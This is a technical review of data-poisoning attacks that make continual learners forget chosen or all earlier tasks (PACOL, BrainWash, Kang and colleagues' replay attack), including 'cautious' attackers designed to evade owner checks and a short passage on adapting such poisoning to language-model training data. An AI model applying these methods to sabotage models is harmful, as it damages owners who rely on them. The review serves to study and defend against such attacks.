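Label flipping did far more damage than PACOL in nearly every case. On Split MNIST, about 120 flipped images in each of two tasks cut accuracy on the first task from 87.1% to 22.9%. With 5% poison, accuracy fell to 4.3%, which is below chance. A model that had only forgotten the task would score near chance, so this one had learned the attacker's wrong answers.

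PACOL has a real but modest effect on EWC. At 5% poisoning, the white-box attack lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and the margins of error for the clean and poisoned runs do not overlap. The black-box attack lowered accuracy only to 59.6%, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the clean run. At 1% poisoning, even the white-box attack's margin overlaps with the clean run's.

The EWC learner also performed poorly without any attack. It reached only 65.9% on the fifth task, which it had just learned, whereas the generative replay learner reached 94.5%. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, an EWC learner with the same network size and a weaker penalty scored 73.2% on the first rotated task and 90.4% on the fifth. PACOL might have reduced a better-tuned learner's accuracy by a larger or smaller amount.

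Both attacks mainly harmed the chosen task. When white-box PACOL poisoned 1% of the data in the last two Split MNIST tasks, accuracy on the first task fell by 15 points, while accuracy on the others fell by at most about 2.5 points from their clean levels or rose slightly. Average accuracy over the first four tasks fell by only about 3 points, so a model owner watching the average could easily miss the loss.

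### Why replay did not protect the old task

Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the penalty-based methods. Their figures support this for label flipping on Rotation MNIST, where 5% poison lowered the replay learner's accuracy by 77 points and EWC's by 30. They don't support it for PACOL, where the same share of white-box poison lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the replay learner, 7.5 for EWC, and about 12 each for SI and online EWC. The comparison isn't exact, because the replay learner used a different network and the attacker could change each pixel by only 16/255, against 25.5/255 for the others. But the replay learner was still much more accurate on the first task after PACOL than EWC was without an attack, so these results give no reason to replace replay with a penalty.

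It is still surprising that replay failed against so few flipped examples. With the usual weighting, each earlier task gets as much weight as the new one. If 1% of the new data are flipped examples of the first task, the replayed examples of that task outweigh them by about a hundred to one. A network that could not tell the generated images from the real ones should therefore keep giving the right answers.

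There are two plausible explanations, neither of which Liu and Ditzler tested. The network may learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, labeling the generated images correctly and the real ones incorrectly. Or, because the old classifier labels the replayed images, it may mislabel them during the fifth task once the fourth has corrupted it. Repeating the attack on a learner that stores real examples with their original labels would help distinguish these explanations from a more general weakness of replay.

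Split CIFAR-10 was the exception. With 1% poison, accuracy on the first task fell from 78.3% to 76.9% under either attack. With 3%, it fell to 71.9% under label flipping and 76.3% under white-box PACOL. Even with 5%, PACOL only lowered it to 75.6%. PACOL's matching procedure can't be the only reason for the weak result at 1%, since the flipped examples it imitates were just as ineffective. Photographs of one class vary much more than images of one handwritten digit, so the network may have memorized the few wrong labels without changing its answers to other pictures.

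The clean scores on Split CIFAR-10 are a little puzzling. Generative replay nearly collapsed on photographs in the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, although that test involved 100 classes. On Split CIFAR-10 it averaged 79% over the five tasks. That score would be very high if the learner had to choose among all ten classes, and easier to explain if it only had to choose between the two classes in each task.

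### More poison and a simpler attack

PACOL grew out of an attack that Li and Ditzler published in 2022. The Liu and Ditzler paper is by the same two researchers, but its title page prints Huayu Li's surname as Liu. The earlier attack also imitates the gradient of flipped examples, but it matches only the gradient's direction, and only at the parameters the victim has when the new task begins. The attacker always has white-box access and computes fresh poison from the victim's current network before each new task. Generating 500 poisoned images took about 1.8 seconds on a graphics processor, so computing time would hardly deter anyone.

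Li and Ditzler leave the penalty out of the attacker's calculations. This approximation is reasonable for the first training step, when an EWC-style penalty has zero gradient, but it becomes less accurate as the parameters move and the penalty starts to pull them back toward their earlier values.

Poison made up 5% to 20% of the data in every task after the first. One test used MNIST Fellowship, which has three tasks in sequence: digits, clothing, and handwritten characters from another collection. With 15% poison, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 53.3% for EWC, from 69.4% to 55.1% for online EWC, and from 66.0% to 54.6% for SI. The paper's figures for 20% poison are less trustworthy because EWC and online EWC have identical results on all three tasks, including the margins of error, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

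Flipped labels again did much more damage. When mislabelled digits replaced the subtle poison, at 10% of the data, all three learners fell below 5% accuracy on the first task. EWC lost 62 points, compared with 10 points for the same share of correctly labelled poison. The malicious gradient evidently loses most of its effect when the attacker has to reproduce it with small changes to unrelated images.

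On rotated digits, 20% poison reduced first-task accuracy from 73.2% to 67.1% for EWC, from 67.5% to 57.4% for online EWC and from 59.0% to 44.8% for SI. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC lost the least accuracy because it keeps a separate record of each task's important parameters, which stops the model from drifting far from the target task's optimum. EWC also lost the least accuracy under the white-box PACOL attack a year later. But the penalty strengths differed between methods, and neither paper varied them to check whether the separate records explained EWC's smaller losses.

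### Training a network to produce the noise

Han and colleagues train a second network, the noise generator, instead of imitating flipped examples. It takes a clean image from the new task and produces an alteration of at most $\epsilon=0.2$ per pixel. Its training alternates between two stages. First, a copy of the victim learns the new task from altered images, using the victim's penalty, while the attacker records the copy's parameters at several points. Then, from each recorded point, the attacker simulates one more training step, measures the loss on the target task, and adjusts the noise generator to maximize that loss.

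Maximizing the target loss alone would also damage other tasks that depend on the same parameters. The noise generator therefore maximizes

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y^{t}\big)-\sum_{i\neq t,N}L_{\text{kd}}\big(f_\theta(x^{i}),\,f_{\theta^{N-1}}(x^{i})\big),$$

where $t$ is the target task, $N$ the new one and $\theta^{N-1}$ the parameters before the new task. The second term, a distillation loss, grows when the model's answers on the other old tasks depart from what they were. The attacker thus uses the same idea as learning without forgetting (LwF) to protect every task except the target.

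Han and colleagues tested the attack on sequences of five tasks, poisoning the fifth. The table gives final accuracy on the target task in percent. "No penalty" means plain sequential training on clean data.

| Learner and data | Target | No penalty, clean | Penalty, clean | Penalty, random noise | Penalty, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, shuffled pixels | task 1 | 80.6 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 60.1 |
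| EWC, shuffled pixels | task 2 | 88.2 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 56.3 |
| SI, shuffled pixels | task 1 | 80.6 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 51.9 |
| SI, shuffled pixels | task 2 | 88.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| EWC, Split MNIST | task 1 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 38.3 |
| EWC, Split MNIST | task 2 | 59.0 | 74.2 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
| SI, Split MNIST | task 1 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| SI, Split MNIST | task 2 | 59.0 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 |

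The results on shuffled digits are the strongest evidence in these three papers that correctly labelled data can erase a chosen task. The learners remembered that task well without an attack. Random noise lowered their accuracy on it by at most 4 points, while the attack lowered it by 30 to 40, leaving them 20 to 32 points below a learner with no penalty trained on clean data. Accuracy on the new task was about 96%, compared with 97% without the attack, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

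The distillation term prevented much of the damage to the other tasks. With EWC, backward transfer (BWT) on the three earlier tasks that weren't targets was −1.3 points after clean training, −7.2 after an attack without the term and −2.0 after an attack with it. For SI, the figures were −0.9, −6.0 and −2.4. But when the attacker targeted SI's second task, accuracy on the first still fell from 91.0% to 85.8%.

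The evidence from Split MNIST is weaker. Random noise accounted for about half of EWC's loss on the second task, and some of the other effects are only a few points, with no margins of error to show whether they exceed chance. When Han and colleagues targeted SI's first task, it lost 8.5 points, but the fourth task lost 12.7 and the third gained 12.3. They attribute this to strokes that different digits share, as 1 and 7 do, which make it hard to disturb one task without affecting another. Tasks with shuffled pixels don't resemble each other in this way, so they probably make selective attacks look easier than they would be on related tasks.

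Han and colleagues' attack causes much larger losses on shuffled digits than PACOL does, but their attacker alters every image in the new task, can change each pixel twice as much as PACOL could against penalty-based learners, and knows the victim's penalty. Nobody has compared the two under the same limits, so the larger losses don't show that Han and colleagues' method is better.

### From small image classifiers to larger models

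All three papers used networks that were small even at the time, on images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels and sequences of three to five tasks. This is enough to show that digit recognizers protected by EWC or SI can lose a chosen task to correctly labelled data, and nothing about the penalty rules this out in a larger network. But the experiments don't establish how much poison a larger network would withstand, and the weak results on Split CIFAR-10 suggest that rates measured on digits don't apply even to small photographs.

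Later work on poisoning has only partly filled the gap. Kluss and Bunzel still used MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2026. The same year, Hu and Duan also attacked a pretrained vision transformer, a much larger image model, with all its parameters frozen except those in one added layer. Its accuracy was more stable under attack than a small network's trained from scratch. They attribute this to the features the frozen part had already learned, which poisoned data cannot change. However, the two models were trained on different datasets and the attacks aimed at overall performance, so this is only indirect evidence about erasing one chosen task.

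How long the damage lasts is also unknown. In all three papers, the researchers poisoned the last task and measured accuracy right after it. A deployed system would keep learning new tasks, and clean data from a related task might restore some of the lost ability. Continued training could equally make the loss worse.

Language models forget when they learn in sequence, even with no attacker. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection (2026)* reports that ordinary training on medical questions lowered the score of Qwen3, an openly released language model, by 32.5 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Over the whole sequence of tasks, BWT was −18.5 points, and choosing the training examples by their gradients improved it to −4.3. The choice of examples can therefore greatly affect what such a model forgets, and an attacker who supplies data has some control over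 that choice.

The underlying mechanism seems to be the one these attacks exploit. *Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* sorted questions into those a language model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained the model on the second group. Forgetting was concentrated among the known questions whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the new ones. Forgetting also occurred with low-rank adaptation, a less resource-intensive form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

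Neither of these papers tested an attack. PACOL would need changes to work on text, because a pixel can shift by a tenth of its range without anyone noticing, but a word can't be adjusted so slightly. An attacker would have to write or select whole passages whose gradients oppose those of the target ability and that are accurate enough to pass as ordinary training data.

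## Testing whether later data can erase all earlier tasks

The attacks on one chosen task all start from examples of that task. BrainWash attacks every earlier task at once without using any of their data. It uses only the last task's images and the model's weights from just before it learns that task. Abbasi and colleagues first released BrainWash in 2023, and the figures below come from their 2024 conference version. They imagine a home robot that learns one room after another and forgets the earlier rooms because someone has tampered with the data for the newest one.

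The attacked networks have a shared body, called the backbone, and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. In the main experiments, which are task-incremental, training on the last task does not change the old heads, so the attacker has to do all the damage through the backbone.

### Reconstructing substitutes for the old data

To measure damage to the old tasks, the attacker needs something to test the model on. BrainWash gets it by model inversion: the attacker picks an old class and adjusts the pixels of an image until the model confidently assigns it to that class. The number of outputs on each old head reveals how many classes the task had. For $M$ substitute images $\hat x_j$ with chosen labels $\hat y_j$ from task $t$, the attacker minimizes

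$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(\hat x_j,\hat y_j;\theta^*,\psi_t^*)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}R_{\text{prior}}(\hat x_j)+\alpha_f R_{\text{feat}}(\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_M),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the backbone, $\psi_t^*$ is the head for task $t$, and $\alpha_f$ sets the weight of the last term.

Very different images can produce the same output, so the first term alone tends to give unnatural images. $R_{\text{prior}}$ favours images with small pixel values and small differences between neighbouring pixels. $R_{\text{feat}}$ uses batch normalization, a common kind of layer that stores the average and variance of its internal signals during training, and penalizes substitutes whose signals have different statistics. Because these statistics are stored with the weights, a copy of the weights includes a rough summary of the data the owner discarded.

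Inverted images worked as well as real earlier data. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, average forgetting (backward transfer with the sign reversed) was 5.2 points after clean training, 28.8 when the attacker used inverted images, and 28.2 when the attacker used real data. Even inversion without the two extra terms gave 23.6, about 80% of the additional forgetting that real data produced. The inverted images probably don't need to be recognizable, as long as their loss responds to changes in the backbone much as the real images' loss does. Deleting old data is therefore weak protection against an attacker who has the weights, at least for this learner and dataset.

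### The reckless and the cautious attacker

The attacker adds noise $\delta_i$ to each new image $x_i$, keeps the label $y_i$ correct, and may change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The "reckless" attacker cares only about forgetting and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(\hat x_{t,j},\hat y_{t,j};\tilde\theta(\delta),\psi_t^*\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta(\delta)$ is the backbone after training on the altered images. The "cautious" attacker assumes that the owner checks accuracy on the new task, and subtracts a second term:

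$$-\;\eta\sum_{i}L\big(x_i,y_i;\tilde\theta(\delta),\tilde\psi_T(\delta)\big).$$

This is the loss on the new task's genuine images, where $\tilde\psi_T$ is the newly trained head and $\eta$ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

Because neither attacker knows the victim's method, both simulate its training as plain training on the new task, with no penalty.

### Looking one step ahead

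BrainWash replaces the victim's full training run with a single step of size $\alpha$,

$$\theta_1(\delta)=\theta^*-\alpha\,g(\delta),$$

where $g(\delta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the altered images. The attacker measures the old loss at $\theta_1$, works out how each pixel influenced it, adjusts the noise, and returns to $\theta^*$ for the next round. Each round uses a freshly randomized head for the new task.

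An attacker who looks only one step ahead can more easily ignore the victim's method, because a penalty like EWC's has no effect on the first step.

The old loss changes in that step by approximately

$$-\alpha\langle g,g_{\text{old}}\rangle+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,g^{\top}H_{\text{old}}\,g,$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the old loss and $H_{\text{old}}$ describes its curvature. If the old tasks are close to a minimum, the first term nearly vanishes. The attacker then gains by making the new gradient large in directions where the old loss curves steeply upward. PACOL's gradient matching, by contrast, imitates one particular gradient.

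A made-up example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how this works. A model predicts $y=\theta x$ and starts at $\theta=0$, the best value for an old task with loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The new task is a single point, $x=1$ and $y=1$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. With step size 0.1, one step on the genuine point gives $\theta=0.1$ and raises the old task's loss to 0.005. If the attacker changes $x$ to 1.3 and leaves $y$ unchanged, the same step gives $\theta=0.13$ and an old-task loss of 0.00845, which is 69% higher than with the genuine point.

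With more training, the effect reverses. By the tenth step, the poisoned model is slightly closer to the old optimum than the clean model is. It settles at $\theta=1/1.3\approx0.77$, while the clean model reaches 1, so the attack lowers the final old loss by 41%. An attacker who could foresee the whole run would instead have shifted $x$ down to 0.7, which leads to $\theta\approx1.43$ and roughly doubles the old loss.

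Abbasi and colleagues justify the short look-ahead by citing a result that its error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. That result, from *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* by Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), covers a different shortcut, in which the learner completes its training and the calculation traces influence back through only the last $K$ steps, close to a strict minimum of the training loss. BrainWash takes one step from the start and stops. An exponential improvement in $K$ also helps little when $K=1$.

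Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique in *MetaPoison*, where they poisoned networks to make them misclassify one chosen picture. A single step was too few for high success rates, so they used two, and anything from two to nine worked about equally well. Their problem was harder in one respect, because the victim started from random weights that the attacker didn't know.

They also found a reason why short look-aheads can succeed. On average, their poison did not make the model misclassify the picture within the two simulated steps, but after full training it often did, because small pushes in the same direction had added up. Experiments would be needed to show whether this also happens with BrainWash.

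### How much the learners forgot

Abbasi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with five regularization-based methods. Three were EWC, memory aware synapses (MAS) and Riemannian Walk. The two newer ones were AFEC, which actively forgets old knowledge that hinders the new task, and ANCL, which uses an auxiliary network. They split CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet into ten tasks each and tinyImageNet into twenty. Every task had ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Each learner used the penalty strength that worked best for it, and the attacker altered every image in the last task.

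The table gives backward transfer (BWT) in points and last-task accuracy on genuine images in percent. The last two columns are simple averages over the fifteen combinations of method and dataset.

| Last task's images | EWC on CIFAR-100, BWT | EWC on CIFAR-100, new task | Average BWT | Average, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 | 68.3 | −3.6 | 62.1 |
| Random noise, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −5.1 | 67.0 | −3.7 | 61.3 |
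| Cautious, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −9.5 | 58.8 | −11.2 | 47.4 |
| Reckless, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −12.6 | 51.0 | −14.2 | 40.8 |
| Random noise, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −12.2 | 57.5 | −13.7 | 49.0 |
| Cautious, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −24.7 | 42.2 | −24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −29.1 | 25.5 | −27.1 | 26.9 |

At the larger bound, random noise accounts on average for about 43% of the extra forgetting under the reckless attack and nearly half under the cautious one. The smaller bound gives clearer evidence that the optimization matters, because random noise had almost no effect there on average, while each attack caused more forgetting than noise in all fifteen combinations.

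The reckless attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ caused slightly more forgetting on average than random noise with $\epsilon=0.3$. The attack's noise cannot exceed 0.1, while the random noise has a root-mean-square size of about 0.17 before the pixels are cut off at 0 and 1. This comparison also addresses the objection that evenly spread noise is weaker than optimized noise with the same $\epsilon$.

"Erase" is too strong a word for these results. If EWC had learned the earlier CIFAR-100 tasks about as well as the last one, at 68% accuracy, a loss of 29 points would leave its average accuracy on them at about 39%. That is a serious failure but still far above chance, though accuracy on some tasks may have been much lower than the average.

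The results vary by method. Each cell below gives BWT at $\epsilon=0.3$ for clean training, random noise, the cautious attack and the reckless attack, in that order.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | tinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 / −12.2 / −24.7 / −29.1 | −3.9 / −14.6 / −27.9 / −34.4 | −0.4 / −7.3 / −28.4 / −25.9 |
| AFEC | −2.9 / −14.4 / −24.2 / −24.6 | −1.3 / −15.1 / −27.6 / −38.2 | −1.3 / −13.5 / −26.2 / −27.8 |
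| ANCL | −0.1 / −3.6 / −6.2 / −30.4 | −1.8 / −7.3 / −14.6 / −14.1 | −1.7 / −3.4 / −10.7 / −16.0 |
| MAS | −1.8 / −9.6 / −22.8 / −17.9 | −6.7 / −18.8 / −39.8 / −38.4 | −1.1 / −8.0 / −25.5 / −28.0 |
| Riemannian Walk | −6.0 / −25.5 / −32.5 / −21.6 | −5.6 / −22.6 / −21.4 / −27.4 | −14.1 / −29.8 / −33.5 / −33.3 |

The cautious attack caused more forgetting than the reckless one in six of the fifteen cases. An exact solution could not produce that result, because the reckless attacker can choose the same noise and aims only to cause forgetting. The reversals must come from the one-step approximation, the difference between simulated and real training, or chance.

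Chance may explain much of this. The tables have no margins of error, and some control results vary a lot. For example, adding weak random noise to miniImageNet apparently raised EWC's accuracy on the new task from 56.8% to 64.2%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little.

Abbasi and colleagues call ANCL and Riemannian Walk the most resistant methods, based on their miniImageNet results. But on CIFAR-100, ANCL had the worst result under the reckless attack. The damage also depended on the network's design. When they replaced ResNet-18 with RegNetX, another image network, the same attack lowered ANCL's BWT by about 11 points instead of 30.

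Poisoning methods that weren't designed for continual learners also caused a lot of forgetting. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, MetaPoison lowered BWT to −22.9, and Unlearnable Examples, a technique meant to make images useless for training, lowered it to −21.4. They produced 74% and 68% of the reckless attack's extra forgetting. BrainWash still improves on MetaPoison, since its cautious attack caused more forgetting and left the new task with higher accuracy, 42.2% against 35.3%.

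### Would the owner notice?

A change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large enough to turn a medium-grey pixel dark or light. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for attacks on trained image classifiers, allows changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR images. Huang and colleagues call the same bound standard for poisoning, although they also allow small colour shifts. The larger BrainWash bound is nearly ten times 8/255, and the smaller one is about three times.

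Software may easily detect even changes of 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors caught nearly all images that a standard set of test-time attacks had altered by that amount. The result doesn't directly apply to training noise, which has a different purpose and may leave different traces. But Abbasi and colleagues don't report testing any detectors, and an owner who looked at a few images altered by 0.3 would have a fair chance of seeing the problem.

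The cautious attacker's other safeguard, preserving accuracy on the new task, also works poorly, so the attack is merely less conspicuous than the reckless one. With EWC on CIFAR-100 at the larger bound, new-task accuracy fell from 68.3% to 42.2%. Across the fifteen combinations, it dropped by 12 to 41 points, and with EWC on tinyImageNet it ended at 11.6%, barely above guessing.

Pawlak and colleagues point out that an owner cannot know in advance how accurate a model should be on an unfamiliar task. An owner might therefore accept a drop of a few points, but would hardly accept 42% accuracy after the model had scored much higher on nine earlier tasks of the same size and kind.

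Some of the milder attacks would be much harder to notice. With Riemannian Walk on tinyImageNet and $\epsilon=0.1$, the cautious attack lowered BWT from −14.1 to −25.9, while accuracy on the new task fell only from 40.6% to 38.8%. Random noise with the same bound left BWT at −14.6. The learner was already forgetting a lot without an attacker, which would give the owner another innocent explanation. This experiment comes closest to the cautious attacker's goal, but it is an exception, since the cautious attack at the smaller bound lowered accuracy on the new task by 15 points on average.

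### Stronger penalties, smaller shares and longer sequences

The attack increased forgetting at every penalty strength that Abbasi and colleagues tried with EWC on CIFAR-100, including the one that worked best on clean data. Strengthening the penalty so that the model learns less from bad data weakened the attack slightly, the opposite of what Pawlak and colleagues found for earlier tasks, but it also lowered the model's accuracy a good deal.

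EWC may be a poor test of what penalties can do. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that EWC assigns low importance to parameters because the gradients it relies on vanish when a network is confident in its answers. Strengthening the whole penalty multiplies these importance estimates without correcting their proportions. A method with better estimates might resist BrainWash with fewer drawbacks, though nobody seems to have tried it.

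Abbasi and colleagues report that their attack remained effective even when only a small share of the last task was poisoned. In their five-task test, forgetting increased with both that share and the size of the noise.

In their twenty-task test, poisoning the tenth task raised forgetting from 1.4 to 17.5 points, compared with 2.2 to 14.6 for the fifteenth and 2.2 to 14.0 for the twentieth. These figures are BWT, an average over all earlier tasks, so later attacks are averaged over more tasks. Summed over those tasks, the extra loss grows from about 145 accuracy points to 174 and then 226. Poisoning one task late in the sequence can therefore do more total damage than poisoning one halfway through, even though the average increase is smaller.

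### Learners that keep old examples

Abbasi and colleagues also attacked two replay learners that stored 1,000 old CIFAR-100 images and had to choose among all classes. With plain experience replay, the reckless attack at $\epsilon=0.3$ lowered BWT from −18.9 to −23.1. When the attacker could read the stored images and used them instead of inverted ones, BWT fell to −27.7. For a variant called ER-ACE, BWT fell from −9.8 to −16.6 with inverted images and to −17.0 with stored ones.

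These effects are much smaller than the 24 points that EWC lost, although the settings differ too much for a strict comparison. There is also no random-noise run for replay. EWC lost 7 points from noise alone, so noise might explain all of the 4-point loss in the first replay test.

The effect was larger in a later test. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) ran BrainWash against experience replay on CIFAR-10 to compare it with their own attack. Final accuracy fell from 50.4% to 25.5%, and average forgetting rose from 55.1 to 75.4 points. However, their learner was already forgetting far more before the attack, and they don't report a noise run for this comparison. Stored examples may reduce the damage, but these two experiments don't establish by how much.

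### How much depends on the weights

BrainWash uses the learner's weights to reconstruct the old data and to simulate the next training step. Abbasi and colleagues never test an attacker who has no copy of the weights, or only an outdated one. The outdated copy matters in practice because a continual learner's weights change with every task, so a stolen copy may be several tasks old by the time the poisoned data arrive.

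Huang and colleagues' results suggest that one substitute model would not be enough. Poison they made with a single network failed on networks that started from other random weights. Poison made with 24 networks at different stages of training worked on new networks, including ones with different designs. An attacker without the target model's weights might copy that approach, but would need data similar to the old tasks to train the substitutes, and BrainWash's main attraction is that it doesn't need such data.

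Other attacks on continual learners need less access. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* reports significant vulnerabilities in learners with stored examples, even when the attacker sees only predicted labels and works with images from an unrelated dataset. BrainWash has not yet been tested against private models whose weights are well guarded, and these results don't show whether it would work there, because the black-box attack poisons the stored examples themselves.

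## Testing learners that replay old examples

Unlike a penalty, replay measures the old task's loss on examples of that task, or on imitations of them. If poisoned data move the parameters in a direction that harms the old task, the loss on the replayed examples rises and later training steps work to lower it. Umer and Polikar make this case in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021), even though they set out to attack such learners. They write that generative replay regularly reminds the model of earlier tasks, which helps when the tasks have very different data.

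This protection depends heavily on what the learner replays. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) measured how much a small digit-recognition network changed from one task to the next. On the paper's scale, the parameters moved by 3.93 on average with EWC, which penalizes changes to them, and by 9.52 with A-GEM, which uses stored examples instead. If the replayed examples are wrong, a learner that relies on replay alone has little else to preserve an old task.

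The stored examples may well be wrong, because the learner fills its memory from the same incoming data that an attacker may have altered. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* points out that a contaminated memory can expose the model to poisoned examples repeatedly. A learner that uses a penalty instead of replay trains on a poisoned image during one task, but a learner that has stored the image may train on it again during every later task.

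Generated examples can deteriorate even without an attacker. According to *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (2021), a generator that learns from its own images can produce increasingly corrupted ones over a long sequence of tasks.

### How many wrong memories it takes

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much bad memory a learner might tolerate. Suppose that a model chooses between two classes and that a share $q$ of the replayed examples carry the wrong label. If the model gives the true class probability $p$, correct and flipped labels again pull in opposite directions with strengths $1-p$ and $p$. The two pulls balance when

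$$(1-q)(1-p)=q\,p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=1-q.$$

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the model learns to assign the true class a 75% probability and still predicts it every time. It starts to predict the wrong class only when more than half the labels are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correct ones. If the images contain something that differs between the two, the model can learn both the correct and the wrong labels, and a small share of poisoned examples may be enough to teach it the wrong labels for some inputs.

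### Poisoning what a generator remembers

Kang and colleagues attacked a learner that has a separate generator for each task. Each generator learns from one task's data to produce images that match a requested label, and then stays fixed. This avoids the gradual corruption described above and gives the attacker only one chance to poison each generator. Kang and colleagues expect a single, continually updated generator to be easier to attack, but they did not test one.

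Their attacker has three aims: the model should forget each task soon after moving on to the next, its accuracy on the current task should stay normal, and the poison should survive defences in both the classifier and the generator. The first two aims conflict. When Kang and colleagues simply flipped 25% of the labels, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onward, which the model's owner would notice. The attacker also can't optimize the poison for later forgetting, because the later tasks don't exist yet.

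The attack gets around this with patterns that the classifier can learn but the generator mostly fails to reproduce. A small network $B$ makes a different pattern for each image. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker draws a wrong label $y'$ and a second image $\hat x$, and replaces the example as follows:

$$(x,y)\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{cases}\big(x\odot B_{y'}(x),\;y'\big) & \text{with probability } \rho_b,\\[2pt] \big(x\odot B_{y'}(\hat x),\;y\big) & \text{with probability } \rho_c,\\[2pt] (x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

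The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and a pattern may change 5% of an image's pixels. In the main experiments $\rho_b$ is 0.25 and $\rho_c$ is 0.15. The first line pairs an image's own pattern with a wrong label. The second adds a pattern made for a different image and keeps the correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore patterns made for other images.

The attacker trains $B$ together with a surrogate classifier $C$ by minimizing

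$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(C(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{div}}\sum\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}{\lVert B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat x)\rVert}.$$

The first sum is the classifier's loss on the altered data and on examples from the attacker's own copies of the earlier generators. The second penalizes similar patterns on different images, which keeps the patterns varied. Neither sum measures forgetting, because the attacker only teaches the classifier to respond to the patterns and relies on the victim's generator to cause the forgetting later.

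During the poisoned task, every wrong label comes with a matching pattern, so the classifier still labels ordinary images correctly. The generator keeps only a rough summary of its data, so it reproduces the images' general appearance and the wrong labels but tends to lose the patterns. When the next task begins, the classifier trains on old images that have conflicting labels but lack the patterns that set the mislabeled ones apart, and its accuracy on the old task drops.

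A generator that copied its training data exactly would preserve the patterns, so the classifier would keep both its accuracy on ordinary images and the backdoor. Better generators might therefore prevent this kind of forgetting but leave the model open to triggered errors.

Kang and colleagues checked that the patterns get lost. They trained generators on sets of digits with varying shares of marked images, then counted the marks in the output using a detector with 97% accuracy. A fixed white square appeared in about the same share of generated images as training images. The image-dependent patterns appeared in only 40% of generated images, even when 90% of the training images had them. In a second test, a classifier trained on generated images always responded to the white square and never to the image-dependent patterns.

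The generator easily reproduced shapes placed at random positions in random colours, so variation alone doesn't stop it from learning a pattern. The attack's patterns are harder to learn because each one depends on the image it appears in.

### How much the models forgot

Kang and colleagues used five sets of tasks. The clearest figures come from a set of two tasks, in which the learner classified pictures of clothing and then handwritten digits, using the same ten labels for both. Without replay, accuracy on clothing fell from 92% to 14%. With clean replay it ended at 66%, but under attack it fell from 93% to 17%. The attack therefore removed nearly all the benefit of replay and left accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. With another kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, poisoning lowered accuracy from 91% to 27%.

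On Split MNIST, poisoning lowered accuracy on past tasks to around 25%, while accuracy on each current task still reached nearly 100%. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks ended at 0%, the same as without replay. The attack also removed much of the benefit of replay on shuffled digits and increased forgetting in a sequence of ten tasks with handwritten letters and digits.

How much poison the attack needs is less clear. On Split MNIST, accuracy on past tasks was still about 30% when the share of mislabelled images was lowered from 25% to 15%, but it stayed above 70% at 5%. In a separate test, also with 5% mislabelled, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%, even though the attacker's surrogate had a different design from the victim's classifier. Knowing less about the victim should not make an attack more effective, so the gap is probably due to a difference between the victims or to chance.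 The results include no margins of error to help decide between these explanations.

The amount of forgetting is also larger than the explanation predicts. After the fifth digit task, Kang and colleagues checked the replayed images with a classifier trained on clean data and found that 24% had the wrong label. By the calculation above, that error rate should lower the model's confidence but leave most answers correct. Most labels were also right for each individual digit, from about 64% of the generated images that the classifier recognized as 9s to 95% of those it recognized as 0s.

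Wrong labels alone therefore do not explain accuracy as low as 25%. The generated images may be so distorted that learning from them helps little with real digits. The victim network may also be unusually sensitive to wrong labels. Flipping a quarter of them without any patterns pushed current accuracy below 20%, although the calculation predicts almost no loss. Kang and colleagues don't report the share of wrong labels for a generator trained on clean data, so some of the 24% may be ordinary errors.

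The result may also depend on where the replayed labels come from. In the original form of generative replay, the previous classifier labels the generated images. That classifier correctly classifies images without the pattern, so it would probably correct many of the wrong labels. In the attacked learner, the generator produces an image for a given label, so the wrong labels remain. Testing both versions would show how much the source of the labels matters. Letting the classifier supply the labels would not make replay safe in general, since both PACOL and flipped labels also damaged generative replay.

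The attacker poisons every task in these experiments. An attacker who supplied the data for only one task could poison only that task's generator, and the other generators would keep replaying clean examples.

### Why the owner might or might not notice

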